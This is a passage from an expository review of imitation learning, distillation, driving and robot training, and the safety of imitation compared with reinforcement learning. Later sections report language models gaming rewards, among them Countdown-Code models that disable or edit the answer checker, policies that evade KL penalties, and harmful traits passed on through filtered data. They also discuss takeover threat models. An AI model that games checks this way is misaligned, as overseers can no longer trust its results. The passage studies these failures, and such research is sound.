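If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the score is log(0.1/0.6) = −1.79. Like DAgger, the method needs the student's own attempts but no reward from the task. It also needs the teacher's probabilities, which a written solution doesn't provide.

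*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), an account of the method by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student model treated the question as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher model's probabilities penalized the phrases that began this mistake, but not the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from the earlier text. A reward for correctness would have shown only that the attempt failed.

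The average of these scores, with the sign reversed, is the *reverse KL divergence*. SFT on a teacher's answers instead minimizes the *forward KL divergence*, which is the excess log loss from earlier in this section. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) defines them for one token as

forward KL = Σ π_T log(π_T / π_S)

reverse KL = Σ π_S log(π_S / π_T),

where the sums run over all possible tokens. Forward KL weights each token by how often the teacher would use it, and reverse KL by how often the student would. Suppose that two next steps, A and B, are good and that C is a mistake:

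| | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Student that prefers A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| Student that spreads its choices | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

Forward KL favors the second student, which covers both good steps but makes the mistake 40 percent of the time. Reverse KL favors the first, which almost always does something the teacher would do. *Muted Distillation* (2026) describes reverse KL as mode-seeking because it penalizes the student for doing what the teacher wouldn't, but not for dropping some of the teacher's options. Reverse KL suits a student that needs only one right answer, but it could reduce the variety that later reinforcement learning relies on.

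### Cost and accuracy

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. That model had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on answers from larger teacher models.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
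| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| SFT, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation did better than reinforcement learning on every test, using about a tenth of the GPU hours. However, that figure leaves out the computing used to create the teachers, and at least one of them, Qwen3-32B, was itself trained partly with reinforcement learning. Pass@64 on AIME 2024 stayed at 90.0 percent after reinforcement learning and rose to 93.3 percent after distillation. The Qwen team takes this as a sign that distillation widened the student's range, but the test has only 30 problems, so the difference is one problem.

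Thinking Machines Lab compared on-policy distillation with more SFT. SFT on 400,000 prompts brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 60 percent on AIME 2024, and on-policy distillation then raised it to 70 percent in about 150 steps. By the company's estimate, reaching 70 percent with SFT alone would have taken about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation as distillation. The higher figure includes the computation needed to generate the teacher's solutions. These estimates extrapolate from a trend, because nobody ran the longer SFT.

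A second experiment removed the teacher's advantage in size. The company trained a model by reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched its teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. Learning the strategy from a teacher took an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation than finding it through reinforcement learning.

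On-policy distillation can also restore abilities that SFT damages. When the company fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal documents and chat data, the model's score for following instructions fell from 85 to 79 percent. Distillation from the earlier version of the model raised the score to 83 percent, while the model kept its new knowledge of the documents.

The range of methods in the student's outputs at the start still matters, because the teacher can score only what the student generates. If a method never appears in those outputs, no score can make it more likely. Thinking Machines Lab therefore uses SFT first to introduce unfamiliar knowledge and behavior.

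Training can also be unstable. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter student was trained on logic puzzles using standard on-policy distillation from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The student improved at first, collapsed partway through training, and later recovered, but it never matched its teacher.

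## Robots and cars that begin with demonstrations, 2018 to 2026

Developers of robots and self-driving cars have a strong reason to start from recorded human behavior, because a car that learns by failing may hurt someone and a robot arm takes minutes for each attempt to fold a shirt. A language model, by contrast, can fail at a problem hundreds of times and waste only computing time. Gaps in the recordings therefore also cause more serious problems for robots and cars than for language models.

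### Adding mistakes to human driving

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a driving network for the self-driving company Waymo on about 60 days of continuous expert driving. Another system turned the sensor readings into a top-down drawing of the road, traffic lights and nearby vehicles, which the network used as input instead of camera images. The network plotted the car's path for the next two seconds on this drawing, and a conventional controller steered along that path.

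A policy trained by plain cloning could follow a lane and stop at signs and red lights, but it often failed to get past a parked car on a two-way street. In 20 simulated versions of this situation, it hit the parked car about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it. In another 20 tests, the car started off course and never recovered.

Like Pomerleau with his shifted images, Bansal and colleagues manufactured the missing examples. Their software took a recorded stretch of driving, moved the car by up to half a meter at the midpoint, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back to the recorded end point. Some of these altered paths ran off the road or through other vehicles. Copying them would have taught the network to crash, so the researchers added penalties. Leaving out a scaling factor, the one for collisions is

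Σ B(x, y) × O(x, y),

where B is the predicted probability that the car will cover the point (x, y), and O is 1 if another object is there and 0 otherwise. The recordings contained no collisions, so without the altered paths this penalty would have stopped having any effect early in training. In a random half of the training examples, the final version also ignored how closely the network matched the human's movements and used only the penalties and similar terms.

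The final version hit the parked car in 10 percent of the tests and recovered every time it started off course. It did less well behind a slow car, where it twice tried to squeeze past and grazed the edge of the road. It also drove a real car, although Bansal and colleagues did not consider it fully competitive with conventional planning software.

On 10,000 held-out examples of human driving, the plain clone predicted the human's path more accurately than the final version did, although the clone drove much worse. AlphaGo Zero likewise played better while predicting human moves less accurately.

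The network did not drive during training, so it was still learning from a fixed dataset. But the penalties added information about outcomes that the human driving did not contain. The researchers could calculate the penalties because the scenes were drawn as boxes, which made collisions easy to detect.

### Copying the wrong cue

A driving model trained to imitate people can also fail because it has too much information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. When the model drives, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model doesn't brake. With the dashboard covered, the same model would have to learn to brake when a pedestrian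 is in the road.

The car's previous action can be just as misleading. Suppose a driver makes ten decisions a second and brakes once a minute for three seconds. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong only when the braking starts and when it stops, which is two decisions in 600. It would be 99.7 percent accurate on the recording, but it would never start braking if it drove the car itself.

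Bansal and colleagues had also faced this problem. A network that sees the car's recent positions may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down, so they hid the past positions in half of the training examples.

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding the previous action to the input in several control tasks and Atari games. The policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but they needed many more demonstrations to perform well, and some never did. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the prediction error and the score. De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game. A policy that was given the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one that wasn't, but it drove only 54 percent as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

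As a remedy, they first used supervised learning to train one network while hiding random subsets of its inputs, which gave them a policy for every subset. They then let some of these policies act, and used either the rewards or an expert's answers in selected states to find the subset that worked best. This search takes far less trial and error than learning to drive from scratch, because it only has to choose among policies the network already contains. When an expert was available, the method needed orders of magnitude fewer expert answers than DAgger.

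*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that these experiments used simplified environments with a deliberately added cue. Its own method needs no interaction, but it assumes that the previous action is the misleading cue. A developer who doesn't know which cue is misleading still has to identify it, and can't do so from accuracy on the recordings.

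### Rewards for the hardest situations

Four years after ChauffeurNet, another Waymo team added reinforcement learning. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) cut more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco into ten-second segments and used 6.4 million of them for training. A separate model rated each segment's difficulty by predicting whether one of Waymo's existing planners would have a collision or near miss there.

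Their method maximizes

E[Σ reward] + λ E[log π(a | s)].

The first average is over the policy's own simulated drives, the second is over the human recordings, and λ sets the weight on imitation. The reward only penalizes danger, so the policy has to learn everything else about good driving from the recordings. For example, if the nearest object is d meters away, the car receives min(d − 1, 0), which is −0.6 at a distance of 0.4 meters and 0 at any distance over a meter. A similar penalty applies near the edge of the road.

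A test segment counted as a failure if the car hit something or left the road. After training on the hardest 10 percent of segments, the methods had these failure rates:

| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All segments | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation in a simulator | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
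| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

Imitation in the simulator (second row) uses no reward. The learner drives and is trained to visit the same states and take the same actions as the human. The combined method had 38 percent fewer failures than imitation in the simulator on the hardest 1 percent of segments. Over all segments, imitation in the simulator did slightly better, though the difference is about the size of the variation between training runs.

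Adding rewards also reduced the amount of data needed. When the training set was cut to the hardest 1 percent of segments, cloning's failure rate over all segments rose from 3.64 to 6.85 percent, while the combined method's rose from 2.81 to 3.38 percent.

Some of the improvement in safety may come from driving shorter distances, since the combined method covered only 88 percent as much distance as the human. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the car much less safe. The test probably exaggerated the method's failures, because the other vehicles followed their recorded paths and could not react. In 15 of 40 sampled failures, one of these vehicles ran into the car.

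The driving policy trained with reinforcement learning alone swerved and accelerated abruptly because nothing in its reward discouraged that. Without demonstrations, preventing this behavior would have required a much more detailed reward.

### Self-play on the road

GIGAFLOW, a driving system from 2025, used the more detailed reward and left out the demonstrations. Its simulated cars learned by driving among copies of themselves. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) gives GIGAFLOW's reported result as more than 3 million simulated kilometers between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road. The paper's attempt to reproduce the results with other software did not reach the same performance.

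Self-play is harder to apply to driving than to Go, because a driver has to fit in with other people's habits, while a winning move in Go works whatever the opponent's habits are. Cars that train only with one another could settle on driving on the wrong side of the road, or in reverse, if the reward doesn't forbid it. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that GIGAFLOW needed nine individually tuned reward terms to produce natural driving.

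They replaced most of that tuning with a small amount of imitation. Their reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They first cloned a policy from a few minutes or hours of human driving, then trained a new policy by self-play, penalizing it for differing from the clone in the states the new policy reached. AlphaStar's training included a similar penalty.

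They tested the policies on 10,000 unseen nine-second scenes with replayed human traffic:

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with a cloned policy | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with a cloned policy | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |

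Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, although the cars left the road more often. That is far too little data to learn to drive from alone, as the first row shows, but it seems to be enough to indicate which of many workable driving styles people use. The self-play amounted to about 63 years of driving and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor.

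Even the self-play row involves some human data, because the maps, starting positions and destinations came from recorded traffic. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a policy trained by self-play that has since driven a small fleet of vehicles in real traffic. Its developers also used their driving logs to set up scenes and goals, but did not train on the human drivers' actions. They demonstrated the policy on a crowded city road, which goes considerably beyond simulation but is weak evidence about rare failures.

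Self-play may also help where a company has a map of a city but no driving recordings. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts an existing policy to a new city through self-play on a simulated map of that city. Self-play does not require reinforcement learning. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains an image-based policy with a method based on DAgger to reduce the experience needed.

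### A robot that practices

A simulator can reduce traffic to boxes on a map, but cloth, cardboard and liquids are harder to simulate. The robotics company Physical Intelligence had its robots practice on the real things. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe a model that receives camera images and a written instruction and controls two robot arms. Its training method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, human corrections and the robot's own attempts:

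1. The model trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then on demonstrations of the target task.
2. The robot attempts the task. In some attempts, a person watches and takes control when something goes wrong. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A second network, the value function, trains on all the data for the task so far and learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
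4. The model trains again on the same data, with a label that indicates whether each action went better than expected. Steps 2 to 4 can then repeat.

The reward is −1 for every step, with a large penalty for a failed attempt. The value V of a situation is therefore minus the expected number of remaining steps, or very low if failure is likely. The advantage of an action compares the prediction before it with what happened over the next N steps:

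A = (reward over N steps) + V(after N steps) − V(before).

Suppose the value function predicts that folding a shirt will take 1,000 more steps. If it predicts 900 more after 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, so the robot is ahead of schedule. If the robot instead drops a sleeve during those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 1,100, the advantage is −150.

If the advantage is above a threshold, the program adds "Advantage: positive" to the model's input. Otherwise, it adds "Advantage: negative." Human corrections always get the positive label, on the assumption that the person did the right thing. Supervised training teaches the model to predict the recorded action given this label. When the model is in use, the label is always positive.

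This is close to Decision Transformer, which is also trained on good and bad behavior and then asked for the good kind. But an advantage is measured against the usual result in that situation, so luck distorts the training less. In the earlier example, 500 safe plays returned 5 and 500 gambles returned 10 one time in ten, for an average of 3. All 500 safe plays and the 50 winning gambles are above that average. With a threshold of zero, a model asked for a positive advantage would play safe 91 percent of the time, whereas the model asked for a return of 10 always gambled.

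Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding T-shirts and shorts, folding more varied laundry, making a double espresso, and assembling cardboard boxes for a factory. They compared the final model with the version trained only on demonstrations, though that version's general training had already used advantage labels. On varied laundry and espresso, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. On T-shirts and shorts, practice made the robot faster, but the success rate was already close to its maximum. The final success rate was above 90 percent on every task except varied laundry, which the researchers scored on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

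The robot practiced little by the standards of simulated learning. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts, with no human corrections, raised throughput by 50 percent. For boxes, it made two rounds of 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. Throughput fell after the first round, then rose to twice its starting level. In a separate test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections, it succeeded 97 percent of the time.

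The researchers did not report giving the starting model an equal number of extra demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show whether practice was the best use of the time. They argue that people cannot teach a robot everything through demonstrations and corrections. Taking over from a robot is disruptive, and an operator who steps in to prevent a spill does not teach the robot to work faster. In their system, corrections mostly fix large mistakes and help the robot past obstacles it would not overcome alone, while the robot's own attempts improve the details.

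RECAP still needs people to label outcomes and reset the scene. It has no special method for exploration and relies on the policy's randomness and on human corrections to try new things. Amin and colleagues consider this approach to exploration reasonable if the policy learned from demonstrations already behaves sensibly.

### Actions that cloning leaves out

A cloned policy may behave sensibly and still be a poor starting point for reinforcement learning, because it may never take an action it needs. If a demonstrator uses a certain grip one time in ten, there is a 35 percent chance that ten recorded grasps will not include it. Cloning then gives that grip a probability of zero, so later reinforcement learning never tries it. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* that in some tasks, no number of attempts can fix this.

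Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere would bring the grip back, but it would also spoil actions that the policy had learned well. Their method, PostBC, adds randomness only where the demonstrations leave doubt. In the simplest case, cloning estimates the probability of an action as n(a)/n, where n(a) is how often the demonstrator took it and n is the number of recorded visits to that state. PostBC mixes this with

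(n(a) + 1) / (n + A),

where A is the number of possible actions. With four possible grips and ten recorded grasps, a grip that never appeared gets a probability of 1/14, or about 7 percent. After 1,000 grasps it gets only 0.1 percent. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the mixture's guarantee on regret is as good as cloning's, up to a constant factor, while it keeps a reasonable probability on everything the demonstrator might do.

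A robot arm's movements are continuous, so the researchers cannot count them. Instead, they train a group of networks on random resamplings of the demonstrations and measure how much the networks' predictions differ in each state. They then add noise of about that size to the recorded actions and train the final policy on the result. They use the disagreement to decide where the learner should vary its behavior, whereas Brantley and colleagues used it to keep a learner away from unfamiliar states.

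The table gives average success rates on 16 simulated manipulation tasks. After its practice attempts, each policy proposed several actions at every step, and a value function trained on those attempts picked the best.

| Pretraining | Before practice | After 1,000 attempts | After 2,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 22.2% | 33.1% | 36.3% |
| Cloning with equal noise everywhere | 20.9% | 43.1% | 47.6% |
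| PostBC | 23.5% | 55.1% | 63.4% |

The policies had about the same success rates before practice, so those rates didn't predict the difference. TailSFT showed something similar in language models.

On a real robot arm, cloning and PostBC each started from ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot. After 100 practice attempts, cloning improved from 3 successes in 20 to 5, and PostBC from 7 to 13. On a second task, picking up a banana, cloning improved from 2 to 10 and PostBC from 4 to 16. The samples are small, but the results agree with the simulations.

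The benefit may come mainly from better proposals rather than better exploration. On one simulated lifting task, Wagenmaker and colleagues tested different combinations of policies for collecting practice attempts and for proposing actions afterward. PostBC's proposals succeeded about 82 percent of the time whichever policy had collected the attempts. Cloning's proposals succeeded 68 percent of the time when cloning had collected them, but only 29 percent when PostBC had. So in that task, success depended on having a good action among the proposals for the value function to choose from.

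### One hundred demonstrations or two hundred

More demonstrations should also fill gaps in the recordings. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined how many demonstrations are needed before compounding errors stop being the main problem. It measured this indirectly through action chunking, in which a policy executes several actions before taking a new observation. Zhang and colleagues had argued that chunking helps by limiting compounding errors. If so, a policy with fewer such errors should do best when it takes a new observation after every action.

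In the main task, a simulated robot picks up a table leg and screws it into a tabletop. The demonstrations came from a program that chose its actions using only information also available to the learner. With 100 demonstrations, the learner did best when it carried out four actions between observations. With 200 or more, it did best with one, and increasing the number of demonstrations to 1,000 made little further difference. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a relatively small dataset may be one reason chunking helped in Zhang and colleagues' tool-hanging experiment.

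The threshold comes from one task and concerns the best number of actions to carry out at a time. It does not mean that 200 demonstrations are enough to learn a task.

Policies trained on human demonstrations still worked best when they carried out several actions at a time, even with 200 demonstrations or more. Zeng and colleagues attribute this mainly to the policy's limited memory. People pause, realign a part a few times and then insert it. The policy receives only the last two images, which don't show how long it has paused or how often it has realigned, so it may hover over the hole until time runs out. Carrying out a longer chunk of actions gets it past this point. When the researchers added pauses and repeated alignments to the program's demonstrations, the same pattern appeared. Three rounds of expert corrections taught the policy to avoid missed insertions but did not stop the endless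 realigning, because the corrections contained the same kind of behavior.

Giving the policy a longer history worked better. With 16 or 20 images and 200 human demonstrations of the table task, it did best when it received new images after every one or two actions. On a real robot that had to tip a single pill out of a bottle, the best policy with two images succeeded in 15 of 20 trials, and the best with eight images succeeded in 18. On a second real task, sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag, the figures were 16 and 17, too small a difference to show which was better.

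De Haan and colleagues found that history made cloned policies worse. Zeng and colleagues think that larger datasets and better network designs have since reduced that risk, but it has not disappeared. With 12 images instead of eight, the best result fell to 15 of 20 on both real tasks. They attribute the drop to the fact that a longer history requires more data.

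## Imitation as a safer alternative in unfamiliar situations, 2021 to 2026

Reinforcement learning trains a model to repeat any behavior that raises its reward, including unwanted behavior. DeepSeek saw this when R1 learned to exploit flaws in the model that scored its answers. Imitation learning gives a model no reward to exploit, so some researchers prefer it even where it performs worse.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) applies this argument to extremely capable systems. Training pushes an imitator toward being indistinguishable from a person. No person has taken control of all humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and accepted extinction would be easy to tell from a person, so better training should make this less likely. Reinforcement learning instead trains for competence, so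 a more capable learner is better at finding whatever raises its reward, whether or not a person would do it.

David Krueger argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that a good imitator of human decisions would have to reproduce the planning behind them, and might then plan far more thoroughly than people do. Cohen and Hutter reply that the training data show human planning, including its limits, and that a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human plans from optimal ones.

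This reply is convincing for situations that the data cover. But one reason nobody has taken control of humanity is that nobody has been able to, so no recording shows what people would do with that ability. The car in the lane has a milder version of the same problem, and a cloned policy may still crash at the edge of the lane. Its mistakes there at least don't come from a search for high reward, which is a real but limited advantage over reinforcement learning with a flawed reward.

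### An imitator that asks for help

An imitator would be safer if it could recognize unfamiliar situations and hand over control. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes such an imitator for environments that never restart. Earlier theory, including that behind DAgger, assumed that the learner could start again after a failure.

Their imitator keeps many models of the demonstrator. Each has a weight, which is the probability that it is the right model given the demonstrator's choices so far. At each step, the imitator does the following:

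1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the credible ones. A model is credible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it, where α is a small number chosen by the designer.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any credible model gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

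Suppose two models disagree about what a driver would do when a box falls onto the road:

| | Weight | Brake | Swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Weighted average | – | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Lowest probability | – | 0.7 | 0 |

The imitator brakes with probability 0.7 and asks with probability 0.3. It never swerves on its own, whereas an imitator that averaged the two models would swerve with probability 0.12.

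If the demonstrator swerves, model A must be wrong and its weight falls to zero. If the demonstrator brakes, model A's weight rises to 0.6/0.88, or about 0.68. With α = 0.01, the imitator drops model B once its weight is below 1 percent, which takes 12 braking answers, and then stops asking in this situation. Since it asks 30 percent of the time until then, getting 12 answers takes about 40 encounters with fallen boxes.

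Only the demonstrator's choices change the weights, so the imitator avoids the self-delusion of treating its own actions as an expert's.

### What the guarantee requires

If one model is exactly right and remains credible, the lowest probability that any credible model assigns to an action cannot exceed the demonstrator's true probability of taking it. If the imitator queries the demonstrator with probability q, the demonstrator's answers add q times that true probability to the action's total. Each action is therefore at most 1 + q times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in control, and an action that the demonstrator would never take has probability zero.

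The guarantee is weaker for actions that are merely rare, because these factors multiply. In the worst case, they could make an event 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely over 100 steps. The imitator therefore has to ask the demonstrator less often as it learns. Cohen and colleagues prove that the sum of q³ over the imitator's whole lifetime has a finite expected value, so q must tend toward zero. They also prove that, over a fixed number of steps, the upper bound on the imitator's chance of causing an event falls as the demonstrator's chance p of causing it falls, but only very slowly, roughly as 1/(log 1/p)³.

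These results need several assumptions:

- One of the models must match the demonstrator exactly. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic.
- The designer must set α well below w, the starting weight of the true model. The probability of ever dropping the true model is at most α/w, which is 1 percent for w = 0.1 and α = 0.001. But the designer doesn't know w.
- For the guarantee about rare events, the environment must respond in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator takes an action.

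The guaranteed limit on questions is also extremely loose. The bound on the sum of q³ is

A × (24/w + 12) / α³,

where A is the number of actions. With two actions and the values above, this comes to about 500 billion, so the theorem would allow the imitator to ask at every step for 500 billion steps.

The imitator needed far fewer questions in a small simulation. The demonstrator worked for a travel agency and chose restaurant features for three clients, who would leave if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million models, including the true one. Over 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 questions, and no client left in any of 20 runs. About three in eight steps called for a recommendation, so the imitator asked a question on about 4 percent of those steps.

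Keeping every plausible model of a person is impractical, but simpler versions of the idea exist. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2019 system by Menda and colleagues that hands control to the expert when several trained imitators disagree enough. A 2021 system by Hoque and colleagues leaves the expert in control until the estimated error is well below the level that triggered the request, so it asks the expert more questions but interrupts them less often. Such systems can still miss a mistake that all their imitators share, and like DAgger, they need an expert on demand.

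### Imitators as limits on reinforcement learning

Developers who want more than imitation often run reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from an imitator, as in AlphaStar, the self-play driving experiments and, commonly, language-model training. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that the penalty may fail in unfamiliar situations even if the imitator is an excellent predictor.

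The penalty is usually based on the reverse KL divergence, as in on-policy distillation, but the imitator replaces the teacher, and the divergence is computed over whole sequences of actions rather than single tokens. Suppose a machine has a button that no person would press in some new situation. The imitator has no data from that situation, so it assigns a probability of 1 percent to pressing the button. A policy that always presses it then has a divergence of only log(1/0.01) = 4.6 from the imitator, even though its divergence from the people is infinite.

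The general argument has four steps:

1. In a new situation, an honest predictor has to give some probability to actions that people would never take, because it doesn't know enough to rule them out.
2. Reinforcement learning can find those actions and make them common.
3. A policy that earns nearly the maximum reward may be hard to compute, but it is simple to describe.
4. A good predictor considers simple explanations more plausible, so it is especially reluctant to rule out simple behavior.

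Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealized predictor that considers every possible computer program and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. For every program that predicts people's behavior, another makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, then switches to maximizing reward. Past data can't distinguish the two because the event has never happened.

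If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the switching programs have at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the total weight. A policy that makes the switch therefore has a divergence of at most log(2²⁰), or about 13.9, over its whole lifetime. More recordings of people do not reduce this bound for a given event. Some simple events that had never happened will appear in the new recordings, but the complexity of the simplest event that still hasn't happened grows extremely slowly.

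### The silent teacher

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and served as the imitator. After each of the student's replies, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. Conversations ended at 256 tokens. The researchers limited the teacher's total divergence from the imitator to 10 or 20 per conversation.

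With a divergence limit of 20, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5 each. Empty messages also left room for many more replies before the conversation ended. Most of the divergence came at the start, because after a few empty turns Mixtral also predicted more of them. With a limit of 10, the teacher could not keep the whole conversation empty, but it used nearly all the divergence it was allowed trying to do so.

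A language model that compared the transcripts rated the original Mixtral above the teacher with a limit of 20 in 88.7 percent of pairs, and above the teacher with a limit of 10 in 84.7 percent. Making the conversations longer without raising the limit did not make silence less frequent. A small average divergence per token is therefore not very reassuring, because a policy can diverge once to switch to a new behavior and then continue it with almost no further divergence.

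A policy that always takes an action the imitator gives a probability of 1 in 22,000 has a divergence of about 10 from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the trained teacher diverged more from the people who wrote Mixtral's training text than from Mixtral. But the experiment did not test the third step of the argument, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. It also used only one model and one crude reward.

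They propose measuring the penalty against the cautious imitator from 2021. In the fallen-box example, that imitator gives swerving a probability of zero, so any policy that might swerve has an infinite penalty. If the true model is credible, the lowest probabilities never exceed the person's own, so the limit is at least as strict as one based on the actual person. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator for language. Sometimes no action will satisfy the limit, and the system will have to ask for help.

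A strict limit also rules out some useful behavior. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* argued that people can often recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if they would not have taken the steps toward it themselves.

### Cheating in the demonstrations

Reinforcement learning can correct a policy in the unfamiliar situations it encounters through its own attempts, as it did in Waymo's hardest driving scenes. But the policy can also learn the wrong thing from the reward, and the demonstrations can make that more likely.

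In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models a number puzzle in one file and the program that checks the answer in another. A model could solve the puzzle or cheat by editing either file. The reward depended only on whether the check passed, while the researchers separately recorded whether the answer was right.

When they applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the puzzle. They then repeated the experiment with the models that had not cheated, but first trained them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. All of these solutions passed the check, but 1.2 percent did so by cheating. The models still almost never cheated after this supervised training, but several learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96 percent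 of problems, while Llama 3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

Removing the cheating solutions before supervised training kept Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning. It also led to the highest rate of correct answers of any remedy tested, about 78 percent.

A model that copied these demonstrations perfectly would cheat about once in 83 problems. Reinforcement learning turned this small fault into the usual behavior. The demonstrations had made cheating likely enough to be reinforced, much as good demonstrations do for correct solutions. They may also have influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the check, whereas a smaller model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle's target number.

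### Teachers judging unfamiliar text

On-policy distillation has no task reward to exploit, but a student can exploit the teacher's scores instead. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examined a case in which a teacher gave high scores to a student's rare, badly flawed answers, some of them severely repetitive. Training then made such answers more common until performance collapsed. With another pair of models, the teacher's scores rose with correctness and this problem did not appear. Excluding the flawed answers reversed the collapse, and starting from a student that produced cleaner text prevented it.

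*When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) proposes a filter that uses outcome rewards to discard attempts where the teacher's total score doesn't match whether the attempt succeeded. This makes the teacher's advice safer to follow, but the filter works only for tasks where a program or person can judge the outcome.

### Faults that a filter cannot see

Filtering worked in the puzzle experiment because the researchers could identify every case of cheating. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that a model trained on another model's output can inherit its faults even when the data look harmless. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which made it give harmful answers on many other subjects. They then had this model continue lists of numbers, and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666.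 A fresh copy of GPT-4.1 trained on the remaining lists gave harmful answers to about 10 percent of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of copies trained on numbers from normal models.

The same thing happened with the teacher's reasoning on school mathematics problems, even after the researchers removed wrong answers and any sign of harmful intent. About 8 percent of the student's answers were harmful, compared with less than 1 percent for the control students.

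In tests with preferences for particular animals, this transfer generally required the teacher and student to start from the same model or closely matched ones. A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps explain why. If a teacher takes one small training step, and a student with the same starting weights then takes a small step toward imitating it on any data, the student's weights move at least partly in the direction the teacher's moved, apart from rare borderline cases. The theorem does not give the size of the effect.

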